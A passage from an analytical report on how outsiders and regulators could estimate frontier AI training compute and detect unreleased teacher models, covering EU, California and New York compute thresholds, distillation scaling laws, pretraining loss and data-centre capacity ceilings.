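Counting the teacher's forward passes could put a model like Maverick above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Its own training took 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but forward passes by Behemoth over all its training tokens would bring the total to 1.5 × 10²⁵. The guidelines don't expressly mention a teacher's probabilities, though forward passes run to produce them seem to fall under the general rule. Passes that Behemoth made as part of its own training would presumably count as training the parent and be excluded. On that reading,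 Maverick would cross the threshold if Meta had run separate passes for more than about 60% of its tokens. For Scout, which trained on more text, about a quarter would be enough.

Under other parts of the annex, two identical students could have different legal compute totals. The compute used to train an existing model counts if a developer builds a new model from its parameters, but not if the new model learns from its outputs. The forward passes that generate synthetic data also don't count if the developer publishes the data, because the European Commission thinks such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text.

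The guidelines also define a single model broadly. They treat anything the same developer does after a large pretraining run as part of that model's lifecycle, and they list distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary. A lightly modified small version of a large model might therefore legally be the same model as its teacher. Maverick had its own pretraining run, on 22 trillion tokens, so it seems to be a separate model, but other cases will be less clear.

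The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The threshold may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year.

California's SB 53 has a higher threshold, 10²⁶ operations, and a simpler count. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification of the model. Under this definition, a teacher's training wouldn't count towards the compute of a student trained from scratch. The teacher's forward passes probably wouldn't either, unless a court interpreted "training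 run" broadly.

New York's RAISE Act, as the governor originally signed it in December 2025, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it also covered smaller models with similar capabilities that developers had distilled from them. Because the distillation rule depended on which model a student was distilled from, nobody had to divide up the teacher's compute.

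The legislature then replaced that definition. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended act dropped both the distillation clause and the cost threshold. The new definition, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follows California's and doesn't mention distilled models or synthetic data. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

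In the invented example from the beginning of the report, the student took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and the teacher took 1.2 × 10²⁶. Running the teacher over the student's 10 trillion tokens would take another 2 × 10²⁵. In Europe, the student's total includes this and would be 2.6 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. In California and New York, the total would probably be 6 × 10²⁴, far below those states' thresholds, although New York's original law could have covered the student because of its teacher.

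The teacher is above all three thresholds, and keeping it private may not exempt it. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU's Act may still cover models their developers never release. New York's law applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also assess the catastrophic risks of using such models internally and send the state a summary, normally every three months.

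None of this necessarily puts the teacher in a public database. New York requires a developer to publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to others, and the report doesn't have to include training compute. The summaries about internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. State officials could therefore learn about a teacher that is still missing from Epoch AI's trend.

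## Inferring a teacher from what its student can do

A developer can keep a teacher secret, but it has to sell the student, which anyone can then test. If the student performs much better than its own training compute would suggest, a hidden teacher is one possible explanation. Epoch AI has a workable method for roughly estimating compute from test scores, but inferring a teacher from that estimate is much harder.

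### From test scores to compute

When Epoch AI has to estimate a model's training compute from benchmark scores, it first collects scores on many benchmarks for models whose compute it knows, such as Llama 3, Mistral Large and Nemotron 4. For each benchmark, it fits a sigmoid curve of score against compute. This S-shaped curve is nearly flat for weak models, climbs, and flattens again as scores approach the maximum. To estimate the compute of an undocumented model, Epoch AI finds the model's score on the curve and reads off the compute at that point.

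Suppose the curve for some invented benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(log₁₀C − 24)))

where C is training compute in FLOP. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 50%. A score of 73% corresponds to 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a score of 75% to 3.5 × 10²⁴, so two percentage points make little difference. Near the top they matter much more, since 95% corresponds to 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 97% to 5.5 × 10²⁵. This is one reason to use many benchmarks, including some that the model finds hard.

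Epoch AI then cross-validates the estimates by leaving out some of the benchmark results and checking that the fitted values are still reasonable. Finally, it combines the result with what else it knows about the developer's computing resources.

The method works best when the reference models turn compute into ability about as efficiently as the model in question. For the leading models of 2024, Epoch AI therefore fitted its curves only to models that were at least roughly as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It also warns against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, since the estimates are derived from those scores. The same circularity would defeat a search for hidden teachers, because a student whose compute is estimated from its scores can never score higher than that compute would predict.

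In January 2025, Epoch AI used the method in a study that compared the growth of training compute in China and elsewhere. Epoch's database had no compute figures for some important models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it estimated the compute of 11 such models from their benchmark scores. It kept these estimates out of the database because they were more speculative than most. Epoch found that the compute of leading language models had grown 2.9-fold a year in China since late 2021, and 4.8-fold a year outside China since 2018. Adding the 11 estimates did not noticeably change the results.

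That is reassuring about the growth rates, but it is little evidence that the 11 estimates were right. The line for models outside China was fitted to 60 points spread over several years, so a few of them could be off by a factor of two without changing its slope much. Detecting a hidden teacher, however, depends on the individual estimates.

### What the estimate means for a student

For a distilled student, a benchmark-based estimate is the compute that a model made in much the same way as the reference models would need to score as well. It isn't the student's own training compute, because the student had help from its teacher. It isn't the teacher's training compute either, because a student picks up only part of what its teacher can do, and how much depends on the student's size and training as well as on the teacher.

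The useful quantity is the surplus, which is the training compute estimated from the student's performance divided by the compute actually used to train it. A surplus of 5 means that the student performs like an ordinary model trained with five times as much compute. To calculate the surplus, an outsider needs a separate source for the student's own compute. Developers of models with published weights often give the number of parameters and training tokens, so the calculation is possible for many of those models. It is usually impossible for models like GPT-4o, which prompted the question. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's compute from benchmarks because it had no better evidence, so it had no independent figure to divide by.

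The reference models may have had teachers too. Busbridge and colleagues list Google's Gemma and Gemini among the model families that distillation has improved. If such students are among the reference models, and their recorded compute excludes their teachers' compute, the fitted curve already includes the benefit of distillation. A new student with an equally helpful teacher would then show no surplus.

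### A formula for the student's loss

To get from a surplus to a teacher, one needs a rule for how much a given teacher improves a given student. Busbridge and colleagues derived one from experiments. They fitted it to 697 distillation runs, with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion training tokens. Their distillation scaling law is

Lₛ = Lₜ + Lₜ^(−c₀) × [1 + (Lₜ / (d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/Nₛ^α + B/Dₛ^β)^γ

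Lₛ is the student's loss on held-out text and Lₜ is the teacher's. The student has Nₛ parameters and learned from Dₛ tokens. L₀ is the loss the same student would have reached by ordinary training on Dₛ tokens. The rest are fitted constants: A = 2243, B = 24181, α = 0.321, β = 0.637, γ = 0.764, c₀ = 2.549, c₁ = 522.6, d₁ = 1.315 and f₁ = 0.090.

Everything after the first Lₜ is the gap between student and teacher. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text, so a more capable student copies its teacher more closely. The other two factors grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to copy.

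The teacher's size and training data don't appear separately. The researchers found that they affect the student only through the teacher's loss, which follows a simpler law for ordinary training with N parameters and D tokens:

L = 1.22 + (3355/N^0.408 + 18186/D^0.431)^0.452

Together, the two formulas give the benchmark-style estimate for a student whose teacher is known. A student with 198 million parameters, trained on 4 billion tokens using 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, would reach a loss of 2.79 with ordinary training. A teacher with 7.75 billion parameters, trained on 155 billion tokens, lowers that to 2.54. An ordinary model of the most efficient size would need about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to reach the same loss. That is about six times the student's own compute but only 1/250 of the 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP used to train the teacher.

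A larger teacher would hardly change the estimate. Training a teacher with 12.6 billion parameters on 450 billion tokens takes nearly five times as much compute, but the student's loss falls only to 2.53 and the estimate rises by about 8%.

### Running the formula backwards

An outsider who knew a student's loss, size and number of training tokens could try to solve the formula for Lₜ. But the solution often isn't unique, because a stronger teacher can produce a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues observed this "capacity gap" in their experiments. As the teacher's loss falls, the student's predictions drift further from the teacher's, and past some point this drift raises the student's loss more than the better teacher lowers it.

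The table applies the two formulas to the same 198-million-parameter student, now trained on 128 billion tokens. Without a teacher, its loss would be 2.48.

| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's training tokens | Teacher's training compute (FLOP) | Teacher's loss | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.06 billion | 21 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.36 | 2.47 |
| 2.72 billion | 54 billion | 8.9 × 10²⁰ | 2.18 | 2.45 |
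| 7.75 billion | 155 billion | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 2.00 | 2.47 |
| 3.7 billion | 512 billion | 1.1 × 10²² | 2.00 | 2.47 |
| 12.6 billion | 450 billion | 3.4 × 10²² | 1.90 | 2.48 |

A student loss of 2.47 could come from the 1.06-billion-parameter teacher or from the 7.75-billion-parameter one, which took about 54 times as much compute. Even the teacher's own loss isn't enough to determine its compute exactly, since the 7.75-billion-parameter and 3.7-billion-parameter teachers both have a loss of 2.00, but the smaller one took more than one and a half times as much compute because it trained on much more text.

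The students in the table also differ in loss by only 0.03, while the law's predictions are off by up to about 1%, or 0.025 at this level of loss. A measured loss of 2.47 would be compatible with any of these teachers, or with no teacher.

The teacher's effect is easier to detect in the student trained on only 4 billion tokens, because the teacher lowered its loss by 0.25, ten times the prediction error. A gap that large would be good evidence that the student had a teacher, though not of the teacher's size. Unfortunately, companies tend to train the small models they sell for a long time. The student trained on 4 billion tokens had 20 per parameter, compared with about 650 for the student in the table and about 1,300 per active parameter for Llama 4 Maverick.

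The formula also may not apply to such models. The researchers trained everything on English web text, used only the kind of distillation that copies the teacher's probabilities, and fitted the formula to fairly weak students, with losses above 2.3. Most of their models did little better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K, two standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, so the experiments can't link a student's loss to the scores that outsiders see. Training Behemoth, Maverick's teacher, took over a thousand times the compute of training a 12.6-billion-parameter model on 512 billion tokens. The exact numbers shouldn't carry over to frontier models, but the ambiguity might, since it comes from the capacity gap, which other researchers have also found in distillation.

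### Better methods and better data

A surplus can also appear without a teacher. Because methods improve, a new model compared with older reference models will look as if it had more compute than it did. If methods improved threefold a year, a model would show a surplus of 5 over equally large models from about a year and a half earlier.

Restricting the fit to models of similar efficiency helps only if there are recent models with known compute and comparable methods, and for the strongest models there may be none. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that algorithms have improved so fast that they have driven most of the growth in ability. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. He adds that compute would still matter a great deal, because developers also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If he is right,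 we should expect a leading model to show a large surplus whether or not it had a teacher.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet could easily be mistaken for the student of a model larger than Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic's Sonnet models are smaller than its Opus models, yet 机器之心 lists a loss of 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus, from February 2024, and a lower loss of 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from that June. Dario Amodei has said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If so, better methods or data must account for the improvement.

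The effect of a teacher is hard to separate from the effect of data quality, because a teacher is one way of getting better data. A developer could improve a model by having a larger model write worked solutions, by paying experts to write them, or by choosing existing documents more carefully. All three could raise the same scores. Training on material that closely resembles a benchmark can also raise scores, with little effect on what the model can do on other tasks.

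The mix of training data also matters. According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI measures its pretraining losses on code from its own codebase. A model trained on more code will probably do better on that measure, even if its training took no more compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects some future gains to come from work on the data mix, such as deciding how much code to include.

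### Reinforcement learning

The evidence on reinforcement learning is better, because OpenAI and Anthropic have published pretraining losses for models whose benchmark scores are also known. Raschka explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. A loss of 0.904 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%. If two models have the same loss but very different scores, the difference must come mostly from what happened after pretraining.

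The table gives the losses and AECI scores that 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's article. AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), another Chinese account of the article, gives the same four scores for the OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
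| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two companies' losses can't be compared, because each company uses its own data and units. The AECI scores aren't strictly comparable between companies either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in publicly available ones. Comparisons within each company are safer. Epoch AI's public index also roughly agrees with Anthropic's version, giving o1 a score of 142.7 and o3 147.1.

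GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points in AECI. The first reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then. Models without this training improved by 6 points a year, so they would take nearly four years to gain 22 points. Someone who fitted a curve to the models without this training and looked up o3's score on it would conclude that o3 had an enormous pretraining run or a very strong teacher, even though its loss shows that its pretraining was hardly better than GPT-4o's.

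Some of this surplus may still reflect real compute. If the surplus is measured against pretraining compute alone, it could disappear once reinforcement learning compute is counted, but the published losses don't show how much of that compute o3 needed.

Anthropic's figures follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose by 10.5 points in eight months, while the loss was unchanged to three decimal places.

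GPT-4.5 is the opposite case, with a better loss than o3 but a lower score. If OpenAI had never released GPT-4.5, nobody could have deduced its existence from o3's higher score, since much less pretraining, followed by more reinforcement learning, was evidently enough to reach that score. A teacher also isn't necessarily better than its student, because a student that goes through extensive reinforcement learning could well overtake a teacher that did not. Busbridge and colleagues found that even without reinforcement learning, students sometimes achieved a lower loss than their teachers, though only when the student was larger.

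### Using pretraining loss instead

Pretraining loss has two advantages over benchmark scores: it removes reinforcement learning from the comparison, and it is what the distillation formula predicts. But a low loss also has several possible explanations. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.5 have similar losses. OpenAI may have trained the two with similar amounts of compute, or it may have used much less for GPT-5.5 and made up the difference with better methods, better data or a teacher. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training FLOP, which is the chart an outsider would need.

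The sharp improvement in 2026 is equally hard to interpret. Cotra and Denain find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Larger training runs or hidden teachers could explain the change. But 机器之心 notes that the capability index did not speed up nearly as much, so a conversion between loss and ability calibrated on older models would be wrong for newer ones.

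Some of the change may come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, which may make earlier losses hard to compare with later ones. OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out text set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Don't Worry About the Vase doubts it.

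Developers can also change the loss without changing the finished model much. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate decays towards the end of pretraining and testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. He was arguing against using loss as a speed limit for AI development, since a company could easily make its loss look worse. A company could do the same to hide the benefit of a teacher.

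### When a surplus is informative

A surplus is most informative when the developer has published the student's parameter count and number of training tokens, and when the student can be compared with models of about the same age that had similar methods and amounts of post-training. Ideally, outsiders can also test the student before reinforcement learning, as they can when the developer releases the pretrained version. If the student then does clearly better than every comparable model, something other than its own training compute probably contributed. A teacher is a reasonable suspicion, especially if the developer says it used synthetic data but doesn't name the model that generated it.

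The absence of a surplus is weaker evidence. In the table of small students, the student with the strongest teacher reaches almost the same loss as it would have with ordinary training. A very large teacher could therefore have no visible effect on its student's loss, although a developer that noticed this would have little reason to keep using that teacher.

Llama 4 Maverick would be a fair test of how much can be learned from a surplus, since its own training compute and its teacher's are both roughly known. One could estimate Maverick's compute from its scores, using only models from early 2025, and divide by the 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP actually used to train it. If the result were 3, an ordinary model would have needed about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to do as well. That would suggest that Maverick had help, but the ratio could not distinguish a teacher trained with 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP from one trained with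 half or twice as much.

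## Inferring a hidden run from the size of the cluster

A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips, and the chips need a building, electricity and cooling. A developer can hide a model much more easily than a building. Outsiders who know what hardware a developer has can estimate the compute of a run without knowing anything about the model:

C = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

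This is the hardware method that nearly matched the operation count for Llama 2 70B, but Meta had published the chip-hours for that model. For a secret run, outsiders have to find every input themselves.

### Where the inputs come from

The best source for a cluster's chip count is a company with direct knowledge of the site. Elon Musk has posted about the chips in xAI's data centres, and the data-centre company Crusoe gave a count for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Such statements can be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 processors, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 processors or 100,000.

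Most owners don't publish a chip count, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* usually starts from electricity. Epoch AI uses satellite images to identify the type, number and fan size of the cooling units around a data centre. From these it estimates how much heat the units can remove, and from that the site's IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware. For one Google building in Omaha, this gave 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Some Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

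Air-quality permits provide a check on estimates of a cluster's size. A data centre normally needs one for its backup diesel generators, whose combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand. But the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup power than that, and owners change their plans after filing.

Estimating the number of chips in a cluster from its power requires knowing which chips it uses. If the owner hasn't disclosed this, Epoch AI infers it from data on chip sales and ownership, assuming that chips go into service about three months after their sale. It then takes each chip's peak FLOP/s from the manufacturer's data sheet. Nvidia usually advertises speeds "with sparsity", a technique for skipping some of the arithmetic, and these are twice the speeds that apply to most uses.

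Outsiders can't observe utilisation and duration the way they can observe the size of the cluster. For utilisation, they usually assume a value in the typical range. They can sometimes guess the duration from staff remarks or a model's release date, but a secret model has no release date.

### Estimating GPT-4.5

Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware used to train GPT-4.5 than about the model itself. It estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. Epoch based the chip range on satellite images of Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third-party estimate. Both ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

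An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. With 86,400 seconds in a day and the typical utilisation of 30% to 50%, the extremes are:

Low: (4 × 10⁴) × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

High: 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × (165 × 86,400) ≈ 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The high result is nearly eight times the low one, but this range overstates the uncertainty. The low result requires a small cluster, a short run and poor utilisation all at once. If the three inputs are independent and each has a one-in-ten chance of being that low, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all three are. Usually, an overestimate of one input will partly offset an underestimate of another.

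Treating all three inputs as bell curves on a logarithmic scale gives a more realistic range. From the middle of each input's range to its end, the uncertainty is 0.20 orders of magnitude for the chips, 0.13 for the duration and 0.11 for the utilisation. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.26 here, compared with 0.44 from multiplying the extremes. The result is an 80% range of about 1.4 × 10²⁶ to 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a midpoint of 2.6 × 10²⁶.

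The calculation could still contain errors that don't cancel out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* lists GPT-4.5 among the models trained across multiple clusters, so a chip count based mainly on Goodyear could be too low. The inputs may also be related, since a smaller cluster would probably have needed more time, and this would narrow the range of estimates.

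The table behind Epoch AI's trend since 2010 puts GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the midpoint. But Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gave only 6.4 × 10²⁵, below even the low extreme. The list groups GPT-4.5 with models whose compute Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested that method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For GPT-4.5 the error seems to have been about threefold, which made one of the largest runs of its day look ordinary. Evidence about the cluster can therefore reveal a large run that would be missed if its compute were inferred from benchmark scores.

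### The same chips in 8-bit and 16-bit

The calculation for GPT-4.5 assumed 16-bit arithmetic. The two most relevant number formats here are BF16, which uses 16 bits per number, and FP8, which uses 8. FP8 is less precise, but an H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with it, twice as many as with BF16.

Epoch AI counts an operation as one FLOP whether it runs in BF16 or FP8. The 6ND rule therefore gives the same training compute in both formats for a model with a given number of parameters and training tokens. The format does affect the hardware method, because the same chips can complete more operations in the same time in FP8. If 100,000 H100s run for 100 days at 40% utilisation, they perform 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in BF16 and 6.8 × 10²⁶ in FP8.

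In practice, the gain from 8-bit arithmetic is usually less than twofold. Chips spend part of their time waiting for memory and the network, and faster arithmetic doesn't remove those delays. Utilisation therefore tends to be lower when measured against the 8-bit peak. Developers may also keep some calculations in 16-bit for accuracy.

Published figures use different number formats, which causes confusion. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, and it measures data centres by their 8-bit speed. Its standard unit, the H100-equivalent, is the 8-bit speed of one H100. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) instead uses 16-bit speeds for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, to match GPT-4's training. It finds that the site could do about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. At 2.1 ×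 10²⁵ FLOP each, that is about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or three times the compute of Grok 4. With 8-bit training, the total could be up to six times Grok 4's compute.

### A ceiling for one site

The same formula can put an upper limit on a hidden run's compute by assuming that a developer used all of the largest known site for one model.

In September 2026 the largest known site by computing capacity was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile of the site from August, puts its IT power at 946 MW. By Epoch AI's usual ratio, IT power is 1.14 times the power of the AI servers alone. SpaceX's S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, gives 210 MW for the site's first 110,000 processors, or about 1.9 kilowatts each. Each processor can do about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit. For a run of 100 days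 at 40% utilisation:

Server power: 946 MW / 1.14 ≈ 830 MW

Chips: 830 MW / 1.9 kW ≈ 435,000

Peak speed: 435,000 × (5 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

Training compute: (2.2 × 10²¹) × 0.4 × (100 × 86,400) ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is about fifteen times the compute of Grok 4, the largest known run. At that rate, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training in a week. In 16-bit precision, the ceiling would be 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly eight times Grok 4's compute.

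The chip count is close to the S-1's figure of at least 440,000 processors in three phases, but this isn't an independent check because Epoch AI derived the 946 MW from that filing. Epoch AI's other evidence gives slightly lower figures, with cooling equipment that could support about 850 MW of IT power and gas turbines that could support about 900 MW. If the cooling figure is right, the ceiling falls by about 10%.

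Utilisation is a bigger source of uncertainty. The ceiling is 5.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 30% utilisation and 9.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 50%. No real run comes close to perfect utilisation, which would give 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The assumed 100 days roughly matches GPT-4's training time. Some runs last longer, but the site reached this size only in mid-June 2026, according to Epoch AI. A 100-day run that started then would have ended in late September, while a 200-day run would still have been going in early December. The site's later growth doesn't yet raise the ceiling much, because any 100-day run that finished by early December had to start no later than August. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 was 1.112 million H100-equivalents in August and had risen to 1.475 million, with 1,246 MW of power, by the end of November.

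### Why a real run could be smaller or larger

SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic. According to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, Anthropic has rented about 325,000 processors across the two Colossus sites. Over 220,000 are at Colossus 1, the older site, which leaves about 105,000 at Colossus 2, or roughly a quarter of the total there. Google agreed to rent another 110,000 starting in October 2026. If those are also at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI keeps about half the site, and the most compute it could use there in a 100-day run falls to about 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

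Even without tenants, one run might not be able to use every chip. The S-1 describes Colossus 2 as a first cluster of 110,000 processors, a second of the same size and a later expansion of at least 220,000. Epoch AI cautions that a data centre might not serve as a single training cluster even if all its servers are networked. A run limited to one of the first two clusters could use at most about 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, still nearly four times Grok 4's compute.

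Developers also use their sites to serve users, run experiments and generate attempts for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and most of a developer's research compute may go to experiments. Some capacity also goes unused. Epoch AI finds that data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

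All these factors mean a run is probably smaller than the ceiling, but a developer could also exceed the ceiling by combining several sites. Epoch AI describes training across separate campuses as uncommon and says developers have demonstrated it only below the frontier. It also says GPT-4.5 used multiple clusters, which is hard to reconcile with this unless the clusters were close together. Google seems to be ahead at training across sites. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) called Colossus 1 the largest single cluster in full operation, but made an exception for Google because of its skill at training across data centres.

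A developer that can spread a training run across several sites is limited by its total compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Its largest site at the time, Fairwater Atlanta, had about 370,000, which it shared. Running all 1.74 million for 100 days at 40% utilisation in 8-bit would give 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but OpenAI would have had to shut down ChatGPT. Running only the half used for research would give 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

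Outsiders may also have missed some large sites. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's database of data centres covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The group looks for the largest sites first, so most of the missing capacity is probably in smaller ones. Still, Epoch AI thinks its list of record-holding sites since August 2024 probably lacks at least one.

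### Clusters and recorded runs over time

If developers were training ever larger models in secret, one would expect the largest clusters to grow faster than the largest recorded runs. Over the long run, the clusters have grown more slowly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months, or grown about 2.5-fold a year. The largest training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year.

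Training runs grew faster than the clusters mainly because they also lasted longer. Epoch AI estimates that, since 2018, the number of chips in the largest runs has grown 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold. The first two multiply to 2.4, about the growth rate of the clusters. All three multiply to 3.6, somewhat below the measured growth of 4.2-fold in training compute. Epoch AI attributes the difference to gaps in its data, since many models lack at least one of the figures. Rising utilisation may also have contributed a little, but only 22 models had a figure for it.

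Since August 2024, the largest data centre has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year. This estimate uses only ten record-holding data points, and when Epoch AI simulated errors in them, the rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. Training runs are also getting 1.4 times longer each year, so a developer that kept using the same share of the largest site would increase its training compute about 4.6-fold a year, close to the fivefold trend in recorded models.

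The recent figures differ from the earlier ones because no known training run has used more compute than Grok 4, while the sites have kept growing. The table shows the most compute a 100-day run at 40% utilisation could use on the largest known site at each of four dates, and the compute of the largest known run about six months later. It uses Epoch AI's capacity figures and assumes that 16-bit arithmetic is half as fast as 8-bit.

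| Largest known site | H100-equivalents | 16-bit ceiling (FLOP) | 8-bit ceiling (FLOP) | Largest known run six months later (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | Grok 3, 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Colossus 1, February 2025 | 200,000 | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ |
| New Carlisle, December 2025 | 470,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 3.2 × 10²⁷ | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ |
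| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 7.6 × 10²⁷ | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ |

Grok 3's recorded compute almost equals the 16-bit ceiling in the first row. Epoch AI based its estimate for Grok 3 partly on the available hardware, so the match isn't independent evidence, but it suggests that the largest known run then used about as much compute as the largest known site could supply in 100 days. By the last row, the ceiling is 8 to 15 times the largest known run.

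Delay probably explains part of this gap. A model trained on the whole of Colossus 2 would have finished pretraining in late September at the earliest, and would then have needed post-training and testing. The row for New Carlisle, an Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses, is a fairer comparison because developers have had more time to release what they trained at that scale. The ceiling in that row is three to six times Grok 4's compute.

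The growth in serving users explains only some of the rest. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's total compute grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. Even if OpenAI had used all its compute for research in 2024 and only half in 2025, its research compute would have more than doubled. The size of the cluster doesn't show where the extra compute went. It could have gone into experiments, reinforcement learning or a larger number of medium-sized models, none of which would raise the recorded maximum. It could also have gone into a released model whose compute Epoch AI can't estimate, or into an unreleased teacher.

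The gap may also narrow for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Epoch AI doesn't expect any site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Training runs may also reach their practical limit of about nine months around 2027, though Epoch AI's interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029. Beyond that limit, a developer would do better to start later with better chips and methods. If both forecasts are right, the largest runs will have to grow more slowly for a while unless developers spread them across sites or use more of each site. A slowdown in the recorded trend then would not indicate missing models.

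Compute ceilings are more useful for ruling runs out. For example, however impressive its smaller models were, OpenAI almost certainly had not finished training a secret teacher with 10²⁸ FLOP by the spring of 2025. Its entire fleet at the end of 2024 would have needed about ten months, even running in 8-bit at 50% utilisation and doing nothing else. But the same argument can't rule out a teacher trained with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times Grok 4's compute, by the end of 2026, because Colossus 2 alone could have trained it in under 100 days.

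## Inferring a hidden run from spending

A developer has to pay for the chips it trains on, whether or not it releases the model. Outsiders can therefore look for a hidden run in a company's accounts by elimination:

remainder = total compute spending − cost of serving users − cost of known final runs

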